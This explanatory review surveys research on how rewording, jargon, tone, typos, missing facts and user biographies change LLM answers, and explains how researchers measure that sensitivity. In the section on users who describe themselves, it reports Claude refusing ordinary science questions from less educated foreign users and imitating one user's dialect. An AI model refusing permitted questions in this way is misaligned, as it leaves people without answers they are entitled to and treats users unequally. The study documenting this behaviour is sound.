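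As with hearsay, the two versions provide different evidence. A physician who has ruled out a diagnosis presumably has a better reason than one who has doubts, so it makes sense to give the firmer opinion more weight. The mistake is letting it outweigh the symptoms and test results in the question. The models had to state their answer before explaining it, so most of them couldn't check the physician's claim in writing first. A current model that reasons before it answers might do better.

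### Training models to give the same answer

Developers can also train models to be less sensitive to paraphrases. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) built a benchmark for this purpose from about 31,600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and maths. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, which gave three versions counting the original. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 then answered each version eight times, with the options in a different order each time. The benchmark keeps the 10,274 questions for which Llama got all eight answers right in only one or two of the three versions.

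Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, it takes the model's accuracy on each of the three versions and finds the standard deviation of those three figures. It then averages the standard deviations over all the questions:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A score of 2 means an average standard deviation of 0.25, and a score of 3 means 0.125. Each extra point halves the inconsistency.

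The score doesn't measure whether the answers are right. On the maths questions, Mistral 7B scored 2.73 with 34% accuracy, while Llama scored 1.92 with 74% accuracy. Mistral was more consistent largely because it often got every version of a question wrong.

The training examples contained a question and a paraphrase of it. They taught the model to restate the question in its own words, write another paraphrase, and check that its answer stayed the same. These are the results on questions held back from training:

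| Model | Questions | Accuracy, before and after | XParaCon, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1%, 79.8% | 2.19, 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8%, 68.5% | 1.92, 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7%, 73.5% | 2.66, 2.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4%, 40.5% | 2.73, 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2%, 82.1% | 2.85, 2.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.49, 4.86 |

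On general knowledge, the training reduced the average standard deviation by about 26% for Llama, 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen. On maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while the opposite happened with Mistral.

Llama's improvement may look bigger than it is. The benchmark consists of questions on which Llama was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would probably make it more consistent on them. The table also compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the gains could come from extra training on exam questions rather than from the paraphrases.

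Choi writes that training made the small models about as consistent as much larger ones, but on general knowledge they fell slightly short. The best scored 2.92, while larger untrained models from the same three families scored between 3.12 and 3.27. On maths, Qwen3 4B beat the 30-billion-parameter model in its family, which scored 4.03, but it had already done so before training.

A more ambitious goal is a prompt-agnostic model, which performs equally well on equivalent prompts. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't reliably produce one, so the natural remedy is to train on many wordings of each task and reward the same correct answer for all of them. Rewarding agreement alone would be risky, because a model could earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

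Somebody also has to decide which wordings count as equivalent. Gain and loss versions of a question can reasonably count if they have the same probabilities, at least for the recommendation. But if the training data paired "you learned that" with "someone said that" as equivalents, the model would learn to treat rumours as facts.

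## Lay, technical and non-standard wording

Most of the prompts described so far, even the paraphrased ones, are tidily written. Someone with no medical training might write, "mum's on warfrin and her nose keeps bleeding, its just the dry air right??" A doctor asking about the same patient might write, "72-year-old woman on warfarin with recurrent epistaxis. Should she have an INR today?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, epistaxis is a nosebleed, and an INR test shows whether the dose is too high.

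The lay message uses everyday words for the symptom, misspells the drug's name and sounds worried. It also leaves out the patient's age and assumes a harmless cause. A good reply can use simpler words, acknowledge the worry, ask about the missing details and point out that the drug may be the cause. But if the facts call for a blood test, the replies to both messages should recommend one.

Leaving relevant facts out of a prompt can change the correct answer. If the patient's age is missing, for example, the model may have to ask for it or explain how the advice depends on it. Researchers can therefore attribute an error to wording only if both versions of the prompt contain the same relevant facts.

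Models also need to correct mistaken assumptions in questions. Yun and colleagues cite *Cancer-Myth*, a 2025 benchmark of cancer questions containing false assumptions, which leading models corrected less than half the time.

### The same trials in technical and plain language

Yun and colleagues supplied the same documents with every version of a question to keep the facts the same. They started with 368 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of clinical trials, and collected the summaries of the trials in each, about five per review on average. They filled in templates such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Other templates asked about safety or cost, or mentioned the opinion of a friend or doctor. This produced 5,888 pairs of opposed questions in technical language. Plain-language versions of two templates, for 363 of the reviews, brought the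 total to 6,614 pairs.

Besides GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tested two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and two versions of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer's conclusion about the treatment's effect as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Overall, agreement was 76.2% for repeated positive questions and 72.0% for opposed ones. The opposed questions hardly changed which trials the models cited, so the models seem to have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence.

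The effect was largest when one question asked how effective a treatment was and the other asked how ineffective it was. This may be because "how ineffective" presupposes that the treatment doesn't work well.

Longer conversations also increased the effect. The simulated user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials. The third message drew a conclusion, such as "This means I should get X, that's safe right?", and the fourth thanked the model and announced a decision. Agreement on single questions was 75.4% when they were repeated and 72.4% when they were opposed. In the conversations, it was 78.4% and 70.7%, so the gap grew from 3.0 to 7.7 percentage points. The gap generally widened with each message, except for GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models. By the end, the two users have said different things, so the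 replies can reasonably differ in some ways, but the trials still support the same conclusion.

Plain language made little difference to the effect of framing:

| Language | Agreement between repeated positive questions | Agreement between opposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Yun and colleagues found no significant interaction between framing and language style, so they had no good evidence that framing matters more in one style than the other. Judging by the margin of error, any difference between the framing effects in the two styles is probably no more than two or three percentage points.

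The study never compared an answer to a technical question with an answer to its plain version, so its results don't show that plain wording leaves the answers unchanged. Suppose that in 90% of its answers to the technical question, a model concludes that a treatment works, but it does so in only 10% of its answers to the plain one. Two answers to the technical question will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and so will two answers to the plain question. But an answer to the technical question will agree with an answer to the plain one only 18% of the time.

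The design also excluded some ways that plain wording could affect answers. The plain questions had no spelling mistakes and were only moderately plainer than the technical ones, with a median medical jargon score of 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.52. Every model also received the right trials, whereas a chatbot with a search tool has to find its own documents and may search with the user's words. In an example the researchers used to show a model how to simplify terms, "amifostine" for "xerostomia" became "medicine" for "dry mouth". A search for the plain terms would return many treatments other than amifostine.

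There is some evidence that models cite worse sources for the public's questions than for experts'. According to Yun and colleagues, Kevin Wu and colleagues found in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) that models cited relevant sources much more reliably for experts' questions. When GPT-4 could retrieve documents, its sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of the public's questions. But experts and the public also ask about different things, so wording may explain only part of the gap. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

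### Understanding jargon

Technical wording can also cause misunderstandings, because some technical terms look like ordinary words. In a medical record, "tears" may refer to muscle damage rather than crying.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether medical training helps a model understand such terms. They compared the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a version trained further on medical text. Given a term and a passage from a patient's record, the models had to choose the right definition from five similar ones. The ordinary model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

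The models also had to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The ordinary model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, when guessing would score 50%. Of the 368 terms that only the ordinary model got right, the medical model wrongly called 367 jargon. The ordinary model tended to make the opposite mistake of failing to recognize jargon. If these models were rewriting records for patients, the medical one would explain words that need no explanation, and the ordinary one would leave some jargon in place.

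The study shows that a model labelled as medical doesn't necessarily understand medical terms better. It tested small models from 2024, so it doesn't show how well current ones understand jargon.

### Details that lay people leave out

A person without training may not know which facts matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read about a real dispute in Chinese civil law. The students described it from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the person bringing the case. The law students mentioned 86.6% of the details that experts considered crucial, while the others mentioned 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. People remember their own disputes better than ones they have just read about, but they may still leave out a detail because they don't know it matters.

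The main experiment used 432 court judgments. For each one, the researchers produced two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one without the facts on which the dispute turned. Ten models then predicted whether the court had granted each of the client's claims in full, in part or not at all. The score measures agreement with the court, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and it penalises a model most for confusing full success with complete failure. These are the results for three commercial models:

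| Model | Crucial facts missing | Facts missing, but the model could ask questions | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

These models are all from 2026, so the problem isn't limited to old systems. Asking questions recovered only about a quarter to two fifths of the performance lost when facts were missing. The questions also had to bring out the missing facts. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after questions that did this and 0.386 after questions that didn't, which was lower than its score with no questions.

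When deciding facts are missing, a model fails if it gives a verdict without saying what that verdict depends on. A low score isn't in itself a failure, since nobody can reliably predict a verdict without those facts. In a preliminary test of three models, only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies explicitly mentioned that important information was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% went straight to a prediction.

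The gap is probably larger than for a typical client, because the researchers removed exactly the facts that prevented a firm conclusion, and real clients will sometimes mention them. But the simulated clients in the main experiment answered every question cooperatively, which real clients may not do.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that leading models will do much worse for people who represent themselves than for people whose lawyers write the prompts. The prediction is based partly on earlier research in which typos and grammatical errors reduced performance by roughly 20% to 33%. That figure dates from 2023 and is probably too high for current models, since Romanou and colleagues found that messy input lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance by less than three percentage points. Missing facts are a better reason to expect the prediction to come true.

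In law, wording can change a model's answer even when no facts are missing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models could judge if the ordinary meaning of a term covers a particular case. It phrased each question in nine ways without changing the content, and every model gave inconsistent answers.

### Tone, gender and typing in patients' messages

Patients may write in a worried or dramatic tone, or type carelessly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested nine changes of this kind on about 200 patient messages. Some came from an online medical forum, and the rest were artificial messages written as if by cancer patients. They removed cases where the patient's gender was medically relevant.

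GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med replied to each version. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models then recorded whether each reply, including its own, told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. The table shows how often the changes altered this advice, in percentage points above the repeat baseline:

| Change to the message | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Test or referral |
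|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain, anxious language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Extra spaces and capital letters don't change the medical facts, so the models should have ignored them. Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about managing at home only one percentage point more often than adding exclamation marks did. Much of the apparent effect of gender may therefore be a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt, as Yang and colleagues found with exam questions.

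The figures for tone are harder to interpret. The smaller Llama 3 model also wrote the colourful versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so it may have added or exaggerated symptoms. The researchers checked its rewrites, but a phrase like "the pain is killing me" could reasonably suggest a more serious problem.

Some of the new advice was dangerous. After the colourful rewrites, the models wrongly told patients to manage at home 5.9 percentage points more often than the baseline would predict. But overall accuracy did not change, so other replies must have improved. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that they reliably change in one direction. For most of the prompt changes, advice about seeing a clinician shifted more often for women than for men.

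In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases, and seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. Some of these cases took the form of a dialogue with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the longer dialogues and 7.5 points when the model read a description of the case, which gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the task.

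To see whether doctors also change their advice when the wording changes, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians to judge original and rewritten cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. After colourful rewrites, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points.

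The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority view was the same before and after the rewrite. This table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across changes of gender and tone:

| | Overall | Managing at home | Seeing a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
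| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The comparison includes only cases on which the physicians' majority view didn't change, which partly explains their stability. The models' losses are still informative, because the physicians would probably have changed their view too if a rewrite had changed the medical facts in an important way. The most stable model, MedGemma, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so stability alone doesn't make a model a good adviser.

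The earlier study emphasized advice that recommended too little care. In the later one, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the cases often increased this tendency. Together, the studies suggest that changes in wording make advice less reliable but do not consistently push it toward too much or too little care. Neither study tested current models.

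### Misspelled prompts and non-native English

Spelling can affect how well a model follows an instruction. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) put mistakes into translation instructions but left the text to be translated unchanged. Some instructions were misspelled ("Tranzlate dhiss"), some were simplified ("Make this text in") and some were casual ("pls"). They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three language pairs.

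Spelling mistakes reduced translation quality the most, while simplified phrasing usually had little effect. The choice of original instruction mattered more than most realistic mistakes did. For one of the four instructions, translation quality was unrelated to the amount of realistic misspelling. Another worked better with simplified phrasing, perhaps because the original was poor.

The models could still translate well when the instruction was misspelled. They mostly failed in other ways, such as adding an explanation or using the wrong language. A user can ignore an unwanted comment added to a good translation, but the comment may sharply lower an automatic score.

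Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested a wider range of writing tasks, such as drafting messages and stories. They took requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They varied the prompts' content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (which includes spelling and punctuation), each on a scale from 1 to 4. They then gave a sample of 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models.

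When a prompt was poorly organised and used a limited vocabulary, the models' replies tended to have similar faults, although they did not repeat spelling or grammatical mistakes. This matters to people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to organise their writing in English.

Less fluent prompts also led to worse replies overall. Improving one quality of the prompt by one point raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the worst to the best level of that quality would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. Using a model ten times as large added about 0.21 points.

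Content and mechanics had the largest effects. A prompt with a low content score develops its ideas less, so it probably gives the model less information, much like a legal question with missing facts. Better grammar helped less, and among prompts with similar meanings it was associated with slightly worse replies. A model given a clean translation of each request rated the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two people. The prompts were machine translations, and real learners of English may make different mistakes.

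### Users who describe themselves

Some users reveal their background directly. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". The questions came from science exams and a test of common misconceptions.

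In one experiment, pairs of biographies described people with the same hobbies and interests but different levels of education. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| User | GPT-4 | Claude Opus (2024) | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
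| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, although it did slightly worse for less educated users with some other biographies. Llama lost accuracy with every biography, and did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text itself seems to have caused the drop, whatever it said about education. Claude's results are much stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when only the Iranian user's education changed.

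Claude's refusals contributed to the problem because the researchers counted only correct answers as successes. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. It refused to tell one user which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, on the grounds that the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing and cars, but it answered the same question correctly for other users.

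Claude seems to have imitated the user in some of its replies. Asked about a type of egg, it replied, "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things," as if it were the Texan in the biography. The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, so Claude may sometimes have treated the biography as a part to play. That can't explain every case, since it told another user that a question's terminology seemed outside their life experience.

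All three models are old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated. People rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But some chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have information about a user's education or nationality even when the current prompt doesn't mention it.

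## How sensitivity to wording and units is measured

The experiments so far have measured sensitivity with flip rates, changes in accuracy, standard deviations and agreement between answers. These measures can give very different impressions of the same set of answers. In a careful test, researchers choose questions, write several variants of each and check that the variants mean the same. They then run every variant more than once, score the answers and compare the differences between variants with the differences between repeated runs of the same variant.

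### Choosing the questions

The questions must be ones where rewording could change the model's answer. Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama 3.1 model whether each of 100 patients needed tests or a referral, and it said yes for 99 of them. The flip rate for that question stayed flat however heavily they reworded the cases.

The order in which a test shows answers can also hide sensitivity. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 model judges, which are language models used to grade other models' answers. An earlier version of the benchmark always put the better of two answers first, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked perfectly stable and accurate. The current version shows each pair in both orders.

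Choi chose the questions for RoParQ because a model was already inconsistent on them, so the flip rate describes hard cases rather than typical ones.

### Writing the variants and checking their meaning

Larger rewordings cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for advice about managing at home rose from 6% to 14%. A fair test therefore compares a small change, such as a swapped unit, with a paraphrase that changes about as much text.

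Models usually write the paraphrases, and some are wrong. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks. A human annotator accepted 90% of the versions for one benchmark and 84% for the other. Removing the bad ones barely changed model rankings based on scores combined across versions. Bad paraphrases affect a flip rate more, because each one can count as a mistake by the model.

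Automatic filters miss some of these errors. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) picked medical synonyms partly by a similarity score, and gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation". Auscultation means listening to sounds inside the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument for doing it. Such scores mostly detect whether words occur in similar sentences, as these two do.

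Bellibatlu and colleagues instead checked the structure of each pair of instructions. The two instructions had to allow the same answers, give "yes" the same meaning and ask about the same concept, without being nearly identical. These checks matter because one instruction in their earlier version swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which inflated the disagreement for every judge. The checks can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard, and nobody independently rated the 40 pairs of instructions in the current version.

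### Counting changed answers

The flip rate between two wordings is

flip rate = (questions whose answer differs between the wordings) / (all questions)

If there are several runs, each run of one wording can be compared with each run of the other, and the results averaged. Agreement is 1 minus the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure agreement beyond the repeat baseline as

Δ = (agreement between different wordings) − (agreement between repeats of the same wording)

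A negative Δ means that rewording changes answers more often than repetition does.

Both wordings need repeat runs. If a model answers yes 90% of the time to one wording and 70% of the time to the other, answers to different wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Repeats agree 82% of the time for the first wording and 58% for the second, an average of 70%, so Δ is 66 − 70, or −4 points. An experimenter who repeated only the second wording would get +8 points and wrongly conclude that rewording the question made the answers more alike.

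In general, if p and q are the probabilities of each answer under the two wordings, the expected value is

Δ = −½ × Σ (p − q)²

where the sum covers all possible answers. Random noise makes p and q more alike, so it hides sensitivity. A model that always says yes to one wording and no to the other has a Δ of −100 points. If random noise reverses 20% of its answers, Δ shrinks to −36.

Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this with Claude Haiku 4.5 when it rated summaries for coherence. Through a direct connection, repeats agreed 99.8% of the time and Δ was −20.6 points. Through agent software that sent the questions in batches of 50, repeats agreed only 68.4% of the time and Δ was −12.4 points. The judge was less reliable through the agent software, but the smaller Δ made it look less sensitive to wording. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where its repeats agree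 less than 90% of the time.

The number of allowed answers also affects Δ. Across the judges with reliable repeats, Δ averaged −18.1 points when they rated coherence from 1 to 5, but only −7.4 when the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low". Flip rates on a five-point scale are therefore not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

### Measures based on accuracy and probability

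Other measures start from the accuracy A under each wording:

spread = highest A − lowest A

standard deviation = √[Σ (A − average A)² / (V − 1)]

where V is the number of wordings. Neither measure detects changes that cancel out.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. For each text, they average the model's answers over many rewordings of the instructions. This gives a probability p for each of the C categories. Then

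sensitivity = −Σ p ln p / ln C

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always chooses the same category and 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a developer can use it to find texts that need attention. For example, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had to say what type of answer a question called for. For the question "When did the Hindenburg crash?", sensitivity was 0.67 and the model chose the right category under 17 of 30 rewordings. After the researchers added a note that questions about dates belong in the "number" category, sensitivity fell to 0.08 and the model was right under 29 of 30.

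Their second measure compares two different texts that belong in the same category:

consistency = 1 − ½ × Σ |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two texts. High consistency means that the model treats them alike, not that it treats them correctly. If sensitivity is also high, the rewordings are causing similar mistakes on both texts, and a better prompt might fix them together.

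The sensitivity formula counts random variation as well as the effect of wording, so a model that guessed at random regardless of wording would score 1. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, an experimenter can calculate the same quantity separately for each wording and subtract the average from the overall score, which leaves only the part due to wording.

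Yang and colleagues use a closely related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's probabilities under two wordings. It detects shifts that usually leave the answer unchanged, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. In one of their tests, Qwen3-32B classified the person in a biography as a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female clearly lowered the odds of "professor", but swapping genders changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services, including Claude, don't provide.

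*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much rewording a prompt changes the joint effects of input words on the output. Across 50 open models, this measure agreed well with a simple count of unchanged answers, so the count is still a reasonable place to start.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers six yes-or-no questions in three wordings, with two runs of each.

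| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right | wrong, wrong | right, right |
| 2 | wrong, wrong | right, right | right, right |
| 3 | right, right | right, right | wrong, wrong |
| 4 | right, wrong | right, right | right, right |
| 5 | right, right | right, wrong | right, right |
| 6 | right, right | right, right | right, wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

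The spread and standard deviation of accuracy are both zero, so accuracy alone doesn't show that wording changes the answers. The flip rate between any two wordings is 50%, while repeats of the same wording disagree 17% of the time. The 33-point difference, which repetition doesn't explain, comes entirely from the first three questions. For the other three, answers differ as often between repeats as between wordings.

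The user's experience also looks worse than 75%. The model doesn't get a single question right in all six attempts.

### Uncertainty

The example contains 36 answers but only six questions. Answers to the same question are related, so the question should be the unit of analysis. The excess disagreement is 67 points for each of the first three questions and zero for the others. A standard 95% interval for the average, based on these six values, runs from about −5 to 72 points, so the data don't rule out an average effect of zero. Treating every comparison between two answers as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from about 13 to 54 points.

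Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this mistake with a bootstrap. They draw a random sample of questions with replacement, keep all the answers to each question together, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Models from the same developer can also resemble each other. The 25 judges came from eight developers, with seven from a single developer. They included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash but no OpenAI models. Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for judging which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After the researchers accounted for similarities within developers, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

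### Comparing answers in different units

Once all the numerical answers are in the same unit, a good measure of error is

log error = ln(converted answer / correct answer)

Log error gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. An answer half the correct size has a log error of −0.69 and one twice the correct size has +0.69, while the percentage errors are −50% and +100%. Log errors can also be averaged across quantities of very different sizes, because an answer that is 10% too high has a log error of 0.095 whether the question is about 2 grams of salt or a distance of 2,000 kilometres.

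An experimenter can compare two wordings without knowing the correct answer by converting both answers to the same unit and taking the logarithm of their ratio. The absolute value of this logarithm can be used to decide whether the answer flipped. For example, a difference of more than 5% might count as a flip, as long as the same limit applies to repeat runs.

Log errors can also show what went wrong. A model that gives a distance in miles but labels it as kilometres has a log error of about −0.48 every time, and one that confuses grams with kilograms is off by 6.91. Random errors in the remembered fact vary in size. Elasticity also uses logarithms. It is the slope of the line when the logarithm of the estimate is plotted against the logarithm of the stated amount.

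Log error is undefined for zero and negative numbers. It also doesn't suit temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A plain difference in degrees works better there. Refusals and other missing answers have no log error, so they need a separate count.

### Scores and rankings

Rewording can change every model's score and leave the ranking mostly intact, or change the scores only a little and still reorder the models. *AlienBench*, a creativity benchmark from November 2026, contains examples of both. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three model judges counted how many of ten features, such as the way the creature moves, differed in kind from those of typical Earth animals. The researchers then repeated the test with five new wordings, two of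 which appear here:

| New wording | Average change in a model's score (out of 10) | Rank correlation with the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| "Envision a creature found on an alien world" | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

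ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

With the first new wording, all ten models scored higher. Wording may not be the only cause, because "organism" includes plants and microbes, which differ from animals. With the second wording, Qwen3.8 fell from fourth place to ninth, and GPT-6 Astra rose from ninth to fifth.

Some of that reordering is probably due to chance. The models gave 30 responses to the original wording but only ten to each new one, and Qwen's scores varied widely between responses. If they varied as much under the new wording, the standard error of Qwen's change in score is about 0.8 points, so its drop of 1.07 could easily be random. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied much less, and its rise of 1.20 is about three standard errors. Three of the models were within 0.13 points of each other under the original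 wording, so their order meant little.

Across all 15 pairs of wordings, the median change in a model's score was 1.21 points and the median correlation was 0.75. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen show that most of these correlations are higher than random orderings would produce. It would be more useful to compare them with results from a second batch of responses to the original wording, which would show how much the ranking changes when the wording stays the same. Until someone runs that test, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's advice not to compare scores or rankings across wordings is sensible.

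Sensitivity to wording also depends on the task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to model judges. The model that ranked best depended on the wording for factual questions from the SQuAD v2 benchmark, but the ranking stayed the same for conversations from MT-Bench.

### Average and worst wordings

Three projects did much to establish the practice of testing many prompts. The first, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), changed only formatting, such as colons, spacing and capital letters. Across 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for a Llama 2 model, was 76 points. The paper also compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. When one led by at least two points in one format,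 the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time.

Testing every format on every question is expensive, so the FormatSpread tool searches for the best and worst formats, using half its budget for each. It tries formats on small batches of questions and tests the likeliest candidates more often. With GPT-3.5, it searched 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average.

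Mizrahi and colleagues moved from formatting to wording and argued that the right summary depends on the use. Someone building an app with one fixed prompt can pick the best wording for each model, so the highest score matters, provided they confirm it on new questions. Someone releasing a general model should report the average. The choice made a large difference on a rhyming task, where two models reached 74% with their best instructions but averaged only 17% and 15%. For products that need both, the researchers suggest a combined score:

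combined score = highest × [1 − (highest − average)]

The two rhyming models would score about 0.32 and 0.30.

The third project, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), is a dataset called DOVE. It contains thousands of versions of each question, with the wording, the punctuation and the labels of the answer options varied together. Testing one change at a time can miss cases where two changes are harmless separately but not together.

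The models in the first two projects are long out of date, but later work still tests several prompts. *ReliableEval* (2025) samples prompts at random and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still sensitive to the choice of prompt. An average or a spread can't show whether wording caused the differences, so the more important refinements are repeat baselines, paraphrases matched for size, and measurements on individual questions.

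The measured spread between the best and worst wordings can be too large because of noise, or too small because too few wordings were tested. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. Chance alone would then produce an average spread of about 14 points over ten wordings and 19 points over 30. Rerunning the best and worst wordings on new questions removes most of this error. Testing more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so Sclar and colleagues rightly call their ten-format results a lower bound.

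The average is steadier, but it can hide failures that matter to someone whose natural phrasing works poorly. In medicine, for example, a rare wording that produces dangerous advice matters more than a small change in the average. Alkaeed describes earlier work on the benchmark RobustAlpacaEval, in which even strong models did much worse with their worst prompts, which were often impossible to predict.

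### How many wordings are enough

Estimating a model's average accuracy across wordings takes fewer wordings than estimating its worst-case accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings, the average over 10 random wordings has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the average over 30 has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Errica and colleagues chose 30 wordings after finding that more made little difference to their results.

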